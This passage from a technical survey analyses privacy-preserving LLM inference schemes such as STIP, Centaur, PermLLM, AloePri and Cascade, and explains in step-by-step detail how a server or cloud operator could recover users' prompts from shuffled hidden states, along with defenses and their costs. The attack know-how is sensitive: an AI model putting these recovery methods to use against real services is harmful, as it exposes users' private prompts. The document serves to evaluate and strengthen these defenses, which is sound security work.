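In STIP and Centaur, the party that sees shuffled hidden states also holds a shuffled copy of the weights. Thomas and colleagues point out that this copy is enough to test candidates, because it must turn shuffled inputs into correct shuffled outputs for the service to work. To test the candidate "My", for example, the attacker can run its shuffled starting vector through the copy up to layer l and compare the result with the observed states.

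The attacker should not need to sort the vectors here, although Thomas and colleagues propose comparing sorted ones. In the earlier example, STIP changes the row for "My" from (2, −1, 0, 3) to (3, 2, 0, −1). The attacker's candidate for "My" also starts as (3, 2, 0, −1), and the shuffled weights keep the output of every layer in the same order π. The ordinary distance should therefore work, which would make these schemes about as easy to attack as unshuffled states.

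A developer also can't protect users by fine-tuning the model privately, because the server holds the fine-tuned weights, with only their order changed.

The attacker still needs the starting vectors. A STIP server can get them from a tied model head or from users' requests, but it must then match them to words.

Centaur's cloud company has less to do because, according to Luo and colleagues, it receives the embedding table with only the columns shuffled. Row 812, for example, still belongs to token 812, so the company needs only the tokenizer to turn a recovered token into text. The tokenizer is hard to keep secret because every customer needs it to prepare a prompt.

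In their tests, Luo and colleagues gave attackers full access to the developer's part of the model, an assumption they called "overly idealized." But the cloud's shuffled copy does the same calculations as the original, so it is just as useful for testing candidates.

No one appears to have run this version of the attack on STIP or Centaur. Thomas and colleagues used the original weights in their recovery experiments. Rounding is again the main practical uncertainty, particularly in Centaur.

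### What if the victim has fine-tuned a public model?

Some attackers see hidden states but don't run the model. For instance, a developer might let an outside auditor inspect hidden states for signs of false or harmful answers. If the developer has privately fine-tuned an open model, the auditor can download only the base version.

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* describes an attack on a fine-tuned model whose hidden states are not shuffled. The attack relies on those hidden states staying close to the base model's, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly.

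1. The attacker runs some text through each of several public models and records the hidden states.
2. For each model, the attacker trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder is good at rebuilding only the kind of data it has seen before.
3. The attacker sends the same text to the victim's model and gives the resulting hidden states to every autoencoder. The one with the smallest error identifies the base model. If every error is above a cutoff, the attacker treats the victim's model as unrelated to any of them.
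4. The attacker adjusts the base model until its hidden states for this text are as close as possible to the victim's.
5. The attacker uses the adjusted copy to search for the prompts behind other people's hidden states.

If no base model fits, the attacker trains an inversion model on the victim's hidden states. Dong and colleagues report that their attacks without access to the weights were effective overall against a medical version of Llama 3 8B and against Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta developed by training Llama 3 further.

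A secret shuffle would disrupt steps 3 and 4, because the attacker could no longer compare the victim's entries with the base model's one by one. Sorting both sets of vectors first might solve this, but no one appears to have published a test of it.

The attacker might not need the autoencoders, because anyone who sees hidden states from every layer can count the layers and the entries per hidden state, which helps identify the model. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 entries per hidden state, while Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers with 3,584.

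A server with shuffled weights could also compare them directly with those of the public base model. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) matched 99.92% to 100% of the disguised and shuffled vectors in private fine-tuned weights to their counterparts in the public base. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) exploits the same resemblance between private and public weights in several related schemes. Both papers recover weights rather than prompts, but in STIP such a match would reveal π and help the server label the starting vectors.

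Słowikowski and Majewski note that fine-tuning leaves a model's architecture unchanged, so different prompts should still give different hidden states. They suggest that training on a narrow subject could even make recovery easier, because the model would in effect use a smaller vocabulary.

### How far can the attacker's copy drift?

The matching attack doesn't need a perfect copy of the model. Differences between the copy and the model act like rounding noise, so the correct token is still the closest match if they shift its hidden state by less than half the distance to the nearest wrong token's state. These errors don't build up from one token to the next as long as the attacker keeps choosing correctly, because the attacker computes each candidate's state from the recovered text.

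A slightly wrong copy of the model can still make the attack much slower. If the mismatch pushes even the correct token over the threshold, the attacker has to search the whole vocabulary. At 40 tests per second, testing all 128,000 tokens takes about 53 minutes. A 50-token prompt would take about 44 hours instead of two minutes, unless the attacker noticed the problem and raised the threshold.

There is little direct evidence on how much mismatch the attack can tolerate. Thomas and colleagues ran it on Gemma 2 2B after reducing the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 4. At the best layer, the average ROUGE-L score fell from 1.00 to 0.88 for unshuffled states and to 0.71 under a combined permutation. With 8-bit weights, the scores were 0.89 and 0.73.

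These figures measure the effect of a mismatch only if the attacker kept the 16-bit weights. Thomas and colleagues attribute the result to collisions, which suggests that both sides used the reduced version. But Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token from 4-bit models using a matching copy, so low precision alone doesn't necessarily cause errors.

Thomas and colleagues added a small amount of random noise, which the attacker could not reproduce, to the starting vectors. The score fell only to 0.93 for unshuffled states, but it fell to 0.07 under every kind of shuffle. If fine-tuning changed a model's hidden states as much as this noise did, an attacker who used the base model without adjusting it would probably fail. Nobody seems to have measured whether ordinary fine-tuning changes the states that much.

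### Who receives PermLLM's shuffled values?

Thomas and colleagues write that any party that receives PermLLM's hidden states at softmax or layer normalization can recover the prompt. Zheng and colleagues see no risk in this, because the states go to the user, who already knows the prompt.

In Zheng and colleagues' design, the user takes part in the calculation, whereas Thomas and colleagues assume a user who can't and who leaves all of it to other parties. Zheng and colleagues are right about PermLLM as they describe it.

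But the user needs a powerful computer. In the preparation phase, the provider adds random masks to its weight matrices and sends the results to the user, who multiplies by them for every token. For ChatGLM-6B, these matrices take at least 24 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A hospital might have a suitable machine, but a patient with only a phone would have to rent one.

The operator of the rented machine would then receive the shuffled values without knowing the prompt. If the model were open, as ChatGLM-6B is, the operator could download the weights and run the matching attack. The patient's phone would also have to choose each new token itself, because PermLLM reveals the token's actual ID to whoever chooses it.

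If the model is private, the operator would first need to obtain its weights. Li and colleagues extracted working weights from small models in this kind of scheme, but their attacker could submit prompts.

### Who receives Centaur's shuffled values?

The two papers on Centaur also differ on who sees the shuffled hidden states. Luo and colleagues write that the cloud does, while Thomas and colleagues write that the developer does. Thomas and colleagues published their attack a month before the June 2025 version of the Centaur paper, so they may have been describing an older draft.

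The difference changes who can attack, but in either case one party can do it alone. The cloud would use its shuffled weights. A developer who received the values could attack even more easily. It drew the shuffle π and has the original weights, so it could undo the shuffle and run the basic attack.

### What if two parties collude?

The next table shows what some pairs of parties could learn by sharing what they know.

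| Scheme | Who colludes | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| STIP | Server and developer | The prompt, by undoing π and looking up each vector in the embedding table |
| Centaur | Cloud and developer | The prompt, by adding their two shares of it |
| Centaur | Cloud and a customer | π, which puts the embedding table and the shuffled hidden states back in order |
| PermLLM | Provider and helper | The prompt, by removing the random masks |
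| PermLLM | User and helper | Unshuffled hidden states, which the user could use to work out the weights |

In PermLLM, the helper generates the random numbers that mask the user's data, so it can give the provider the numbers needed to remove the masks. With them, the provider could read the user's token at the first step, when the token selects a row of the embedding table, and would not need the matching attack.

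Luo and colleagues assume that the cloud won't collude with the client to obtain the developer's weights. But customers who use the same shuffled model also share the permutation π, so if the cloud colluded with one of them, it could see the others' hidden states in their original order.

The matching attack therefore matters most when nobody colludes, because it lets STIP's server, Centaur's cloud or the operator of a rented PermLLM machine recover a prompt alone. If one company owns both the developer and the server in STIP or Centaur, the shuffle doesn't protect prompts from that company even without the attack.

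### What else does the attacker need?

The published attacks assume that the attacker knows which layer the hidden states come from. An attacker who operates the server running the model already knows this. Any other attacker could run each candidate for the first token through the whole model and compare its hidden state at every layer with the observed states. A match would reveal both the token and the layer.

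The attacker also has to know how the scheme works. Luo and colleagues tested Centaur partly against attackers who could not tell whether the values were shuffled and therefore used standard attacks. The cloud company would know, because it carries out the protocol itself. Cryptographers generally assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only the secret key.

The matching attack does not require the attacker to submit prompts, but some other attacks do. Luo, Yu and Xiao's attacker trains an inversion model on its own text, and the attack on KV-Cloak needs prompts that repeat one token. Dong and colleagues' method for fine-tuned models also depends on the attacker's own text, although they call the attacker passive because it never interacts with the user or changes the model.

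## Which changes to the schemes weaken or stop the attacks?

The matching attack works because the attacker can calculate, almost exactly, the hidden state that each candidate token would produce. A designer can make that calculation less accurate, withhold some of the hidden states, or keep the attacker from linking tokens to words. Thomas and colleagues tried to make it less accurate on Gemma 2 2B in three ways:

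- They added random noise to every entry of the starting vectors, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1.
- They put one random vector in front of the prompt. Later tokens draw on it through attention, which changes their hidden states in a way the attacker can't reproduce.
- They reduced the precision of the model from 16 bits to 8 or 4.

The table gives the attack's average ROUGE-L score over 1,000 prompts at its best layer. The last column compares the altered model's score on LiveBench, a test of reasoning, mathematics and language, with the original model's.

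| Change | No shuffle | Token-order | Hidden-dimension | Combined | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random first vector | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit precision | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit precision | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

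None of these changes protects unshuffled states. Even noise of 0.1, which made the model almost useless, left the attack with a score of 0.91. But noise of 0.01 combined with any shuffle reduced the attack's score to 0.07 with no measurable loss of quality. LiveBench scores vary somewhat between runs, so the figures above 100% don't mean the changes improved the model. Lower precision did the least to stop the attack.

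### Why noise does more damage after a shuffle

Sorting brings the hidden states of wrong tokens closer to that of the right one, so it takes less noise to confuse them. Suppose "cat" gives the hidden state (0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 0.1), as before, and "cup" gives (0.9, 0.2, −0.5, 0.2). The prompt contains "cat", but noise raises the last entry to 0.2, so the server sees some shuffle of (0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 0.2), which is also a shuffle of the hidden state for "cup".

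| Candidate | Ordinary distance, no shuffle | Sorted distance |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cup | 2.8 | 0 |

Without a shuffle, the noise is far too small to matter. After sorting, "cup" is a perfect match.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell to 0.07 under a token-order permutation, where the attacker doesn't sort. There, the attacker probably matches tokens to the wrong rows. Without a shuffle, the attacker knows which row to match next, and one wrong token need not ruin the next comparison, because the state for "knee" depends mostly on "knee" itself. With shuffled rows, the attacker can tell which token came first only from the smaller effect of context on each state. If noise hides that effect, "knee" tested on its own may seem to match the row for "knee" in "My knee hurts". The attacker then puts "knee" first and deletes a row it needs later.

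The attacker must also have accepted many wrong tokens, because losing the order alone would not produce such a low score. If the attacker had recovered 50 different words in random order, about 11 would typically still form a correctly ordered sequence, for a score of around 0.2.

### Is noise with a shuffle safe?

Thomas and colleagues suggest that noise of 0.01 might repair STIP and Centaur, but add that passing this test is "only necessary for security, and not sufficient". Yi and colleagues make the same point about changes to KV-Cloak. An attack that fails against a new design may need only a small adjustment to succeed.

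The adjustment looks easy in STIP and Centaur because, as explained earlier, the party that sees the shuffled states can use its shuffled weights to compare states entry by entry. The relevant score for noise of 0.01 is then probably 0.93 rather than 0.07. A random first vector would help even less in STIP, because the user sends it to the server along with the other starting vectors, and the server could put it in front of every candidate.

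Shuffling the entries of each row with a fresh permutation would rule out the entry-by-entry comparison, but permuting the token order would not, because each row stays intact. An attacker could train an inversion model to identify the token in each noisy row separately, then use a language model to put the tokens in order. Huang and colleagues showed that inversion models can withstand several kinds of noise.

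### AloePri: noise in the weights

AloePri adds noise to the model instead of to each prompt. Lin and colleagues have the client prepare an altered copy of an open model once, before sending any text:

1. The client adds random noise to the embedding table and the model head. In the embedding table, the noise has the same standard deviation as the original entries. In the head, it is a fifth as large.
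2. The client reorders the rows of the table and the columns of the head to match its secret renumbering of the tokens.
3. It multiplies the weights by secret key matrices, which cancel from one layer to the next.
4. It also rotates, rescales and shuffles parts of the attention and feed-forward layers.

The key matrices lengthen each hidden state, from 4,096 entries to 4,352 with the recommended settings. The extra entries let the client draw different matrices for different layers, and the matrices still cancel. In a simplified example, the row (2, c, 0) times the column (½, 0, d) is 1 for any c and d. The client can therefore choose new values of c and d for every layer, and a row from one layer will still cancel with a column from another.

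The noise and the key matrices protect the prompt better together than either does alone. With noise alone, the altered vector for "knee" would usually still be closest to the original vector for "knee". With key matrices alone, the server could cancel them by multiplying neighboring weight matrices, as described earlier, and then match the sorted rows. With both, the sorted rows contain noise, so the attacker can mistake one token for another, as with "cat" and "cup".

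Altering DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, slowed it from 19.14 to 19.63 milliseconds per token and reduced its accuracy by at most 3.5%. Preparing the altered model took about eight hours, compared with less than ten minutes for a model with 32 billion weights.

### How well does AloePri resist matching?

Lin and colleagues report in their summary that attacks recovered less than 5% of tokens. That figure is for DeepSeek-V3.1. The same attack, which matches rows of the altered and original weights, did better on most of the other models they tested:

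| Model | Tokens recovered | Personal details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.57% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.80% | 1.12% |
| Qwen3 30B, mixture of experts | 5.91% | 2.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 32B | 10.10% | 2.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 14B | 12.36% | 2.37% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.64% | 1.23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 25.05% | 1.62% |

In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5 14B, the attack recovered 13.51%. The smallest model leaked least, so the results don't simply follow model size. They do depend on the noise, since the recovery rate of more than 30% mentioned earlier was for the same 14B model with half the recommended noise in the embedding table.

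The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because a name or phone number usually takes several tokens. If a detail took three tokens, and the attacker had an independent one-in-four chance of knowing each token, the attacker would know about 1.6% of details in full, which is close to the figure for Qwen3 14B.

An attacker who has identified a quarter of the tokens may be able to use them to guess others from context. The renumbering stays the same until the client prepares a new model, so the attacker can recognize each identified token in every prompt until then. Lin and colleagues tested frequency matching and a decipherment model separately, but did not combine them with the tokens that weight matching had revealed.

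They also attacked the model's internal values. Using the search method from *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, they recovered the following shares of tokens:

| Protection | From attention scores | From hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 87.14% | 40.0% |
| Noise and key matrices | 87.14% | 0.82% |
| Noise, key matrices and shuffles inside attention | 0% | 0% |

The key matrices cancel when the model calculates the queries and keys from a hidden state, so they don't disguise the attention scores. The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they appear, because that search does poorly against noise in general. Lin and colleagues' trained inversion attack, InvBert, also recovered nothing, but DeepInvert outperformed it by a wide margin on ObfusLM.

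### What AloePri guarantees

Lin and colleagues say that AloePri aims at adjustable security against attackers with limited means, not at protection from the worst case. They do prove a form of differential privacy, for a client who randomly replaces some tokens before renumbering them. If the replacement alone has a privacy parameter of ε₁, and ε₁ is not too large, the whole scheme has

ε = ε₁ − ε₁² / (4(n − 1)ε₂),

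where n is the size of the vocabulary and ε₂ grows with the size of the weights relative to the noise. A smaller ε means less leakage, so AloePri does improve on replacement alone.

However, the improvement is negligible. At the recommended noise level, the formula for ε₂ always gives at least π²n, because it depends on the two largest squared singular values of the embedding table, which average at least n times the variance of the entries. For 128,000 tokens and an ε₁ of 1, AloePri lowers ε by less than two parts in a trillion. If the client replaces no tokens, the theorem's upper bound on ε is more than 100 billion, while useful guarantees usually have an ε below about 10. The evidence for AloePri's security therefore comes from the attacks that its designers tried, not from the theorem.

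There appears to be no published outside attack on AloePri yet. *A Novel Semantic Manifold Alignment Attack against Embedding-to-Embedding Obfuscation in Privacy-Preserving LLMs* (2026) describes one on a related family of schemes, which turn each token's vector into a disguised vector but keep the structure of sentences. The attacker treats the disguised vectors as words in an unknown language:

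1. The attacker trains one small embedding model on the observed vectors and another on public text. Each learns which symbols appear in similar contexts.
2. The attacker takes the most frequent symbols in both collections and pairs them so that the distances among them agree as well as possible.
3. The attacker extends the pairing from these symbols to the whole vocabulary.

The method resembles techniques for learning to translate without a dictionary. It might also work against AloePri, whose renumbered text also keeps its sentence structure. The noise and key matrices would not prevent this, because the attacker would study only the sequence of token numbers, not the weights. It is unclear how much text the attacker would need.

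### Cascade: giving each party only some of the tokens

Cascade leaves the numbers unaltered and restricts who sees which rows. Ritual's researchers split the table of hidden states among several computers, called CompNodes. With ten tokens and three CompNodes, one possible split is:

| CompNode | Tokens it holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 9, 10 |
| 3 | 5, 6 |

Most operations in a layer process each token separately, so every CompNode can process its own rows. Other computers, called AttnNodes, handle attention. Each one receives the queries from one group of tokens and the keys and values from another, and calculates the first group's attention to the second. The CompNode that holds the queries then combines the partial results.

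Suppose the token "hurts" draws on two groups. Softmax weights are exponentials divided by their total, and the exponentials add up to 3 in one group and 1 in the other. If the partial results are (2, 0) and (0, 4), the combined result is

(3 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 4)) / 4 = (1.5, 1),

exactly what ordinary attention would give. Cascade therefore doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

To run the matching attack, CompNode 1 would have to guess tokens 3 to 6 together before it could check them against row 7. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10^21 combinations.

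As with the shuffles, though, the attack is easier than the number of possibilities suggests. If each missing token were among the 100 that a language model ranked most likely, the attacker would need at most 100 million tests, or about a month at 40 tests per second, so small gaps are risky. Ritual's researchers obtained their better results with at least eight CompNodes and runs of eight tokens, which leaves 56 tokens missing between runs. Even with only 100 candidates for each, there would be 10^112 combinations.

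### What Cascade leaves exposed

A CompNode can read its own tokens, because it receives their starting vectors and everyone knows the weights. It might also guess the missing ones from context. Ritual's researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to fill the gaps from the rows that one CompNode holds after the first layer. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores:

| Tokens per run | 4 CompNodes | 8 CompNodes | 12 CompNodes |
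|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.701 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.427 | 0.290 | 0.230 |
| 8 | 0.355 | 0.222 | 0.191 |

Longer runs make the gaps harder to fill, but they also reveal longer phrases. A run of eight tokens could easily contain an entire password or medical diagnosis, which one CompNode would then read. Such a leak would barely affect an average overlap score.

AttnNodes receive vectors from two groups, so they would have access to twice as many tokens as CompNodes. Cascade reduces this by dividing the groups further for attention. With eight CompNodes and runs of eight, the score was 0.306 when each group was divided in two and 0.238 when it was divided in four.

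All of this assumes that the parties don't collude. Together, the CompNodes hold the entire prompt, so Cascade offers no protection if one cloud company runs them all. The speed tests with eight CompNodes used 18 machines, and a user would have to find enough independent operators to host them.

In return, Cascade is much faster than cryptography. These figures are for a 128-token input to BERT-Large:

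| Method | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.27 seconds | |
| Cascade, 8 CompNodes | 1.58 seconds | 0.203 GB |
| PUMA | 73.72 seconds | 27.246 GB |
| MPCFormer, another multiparty system | 141.22 seconds | 32.577 GB |

Cascade processed an input of the same length in 12.71 seconds on Llama 2 7B and 22.72 seconds on Llama 2 13B, but these runs used only two CompNodes, which gives much less protection.

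In their conference paper, Thomas and colleagues call Cascade secure against their own attack and earlier ones. They are more careful in a later explanation, where they do not claim provable security. Cascade's infilling tests used methods adapted from earlier inversion research, so a newer attack such as DeepInvert might recover more.

### The unrestricted shuffle

When Thomas and colleagues published their attack in May 2025, they had not broken an unrestricted permutation, which mixes all the numbers of a prompt together. They suggest that a future scheme could reveal values only under this kind of permutation.

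A scheme that used only unrestricted permutations would lose much of the speed that makes shuffling attractive. An unrestricted permutation works only at elementwise steps such as GeLU, because softmax and layer normalization depend on which numbers share a row. Those two steps would still have to be computed cryptographically, and in the measurements for BERT-base, softmax took more than three times as long as GeLU.

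The shuffle may also leave something to exploit. Zheng and colleagues considered only an attacker who tests whole prompts. But causal attention still makes the first token's values independent of the rest, so all of them should appear somewhere in the mixture. Take the three rows from the earlier example of the matching attack and mix their twelve numbers together:

−1.5, −1.2, −0.7, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1

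| First token tested | Its values | Values found in the mixture, within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| the | −0.9, 0, 0.4, 1 | 1 of 4 |
| knee | −0.6, 0.1, 0.5, 1.2 | 2 of 4 |
| My | −1.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.81 | 4 of 4 |

The attacker could accept "My", remove its values and move on to the second token. This would be much harder in a real model, because the values of fifty tokens, with thousands each, would lie so densely on the number line that most values of a wrong token would have a close neighbor by chance. The few unusually large values might still identify the right token. The size of the permutation space, (Nd)!, is not enough to tell whether they would.

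### New secrets and encrypted caches

The attack on KV-Cloak depends on secrets that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Yi and colleagues found that replacing only some of them could make an old calibration useless. When they changed the row mix and the marker but kept the rotation, recovery fell from 100% to 1.747%.

They also checked whether the model could still continue a text from a cache protected with the new secrets. KV-Cloak passed 11,947 of 36,120 checks with them and 11,952 with the old ones, so changing the secrets made almost no difference. It failed about two thirds of the checks in both cases. Most of the failures involved lower-precision arithmetic or blocks that mixed real tokens with padding.

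Yi and colleagues propose VeilKV, a system that replaces the disguise with ordinary encryption. A trusted component encrypts each user's part of the cache with AES, a standard cipher, and attaches an authentication tag, a short code that reveals any alteration. The tag ties the data to its owner, one request and the current version of the key. Before the model can use the cache, the component checks the tag and decrypts the data. Text that many requests share, such as a service's standard instructions, needs to be stored only once.

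An attacker who submits repeated tokens learns nothing useful about another user's encrypted cache, because AES has no structure to solve for in this way. VeilKV also rejected all 493,640 attempts to alter a cache or use it for the wrong request, and the decrypted caches matched the originals exactly.

Encryption costs more time than KV-Cloak. For Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts of 32 to 767 tokens, the median times were:

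| | KV-Cloak | VeilKV |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a cache | 32 to 33 milliseconds | 103 to 555 milliseconds |
| Recovering it | 50 to 52 milliseconds | 37 to 494 milliseconds |

VeilKV must move the data to a CPU to encrypt it, whereas KV-Cloak runs entirely on the GPU. For the longest prompts, protection takes about three seconds per gigabyte, similar to the figure that led KV-Cloak's designers to reject encryption.

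VeilKV protects only stored data. The trusted component must hold the keys and decrypt the cache before the model can calculate with it. The prototype simulates the secure hardware that would guard the keys, so a real service would still have to provide that hardware. VeilKV can't replace the shuffles in STIP or Centaur, where the untrusted party has to calculate with the hidden states.

### How cryptography and trusted hardware compare

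Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption protect data during the calculation. Their guarantees cover every attack within their assumptions, including attacks not yet invented. Multiparty systems require certain parties not to collude, while homomorphic encryption can rely on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Both methods are slow. Lin and colleagues cite about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee on a Llama model with seven billion weights.

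Trusted hardware adds far less overhead. The chip runs the model on ordinary numbers inside a protected area and encrypts prompts and hidden states whenever they leave it, so the server's operator can't read them. Lin and colleagues report that PipeLLM, one such system, reduces throughput by less than 20% on models with 13 to 175 billion weights. However, the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a way to read the protected area from outside. Many data centers still run older chips without these protections, which is why ByteDance wanted a scheme like AloePri that works on any hardware.
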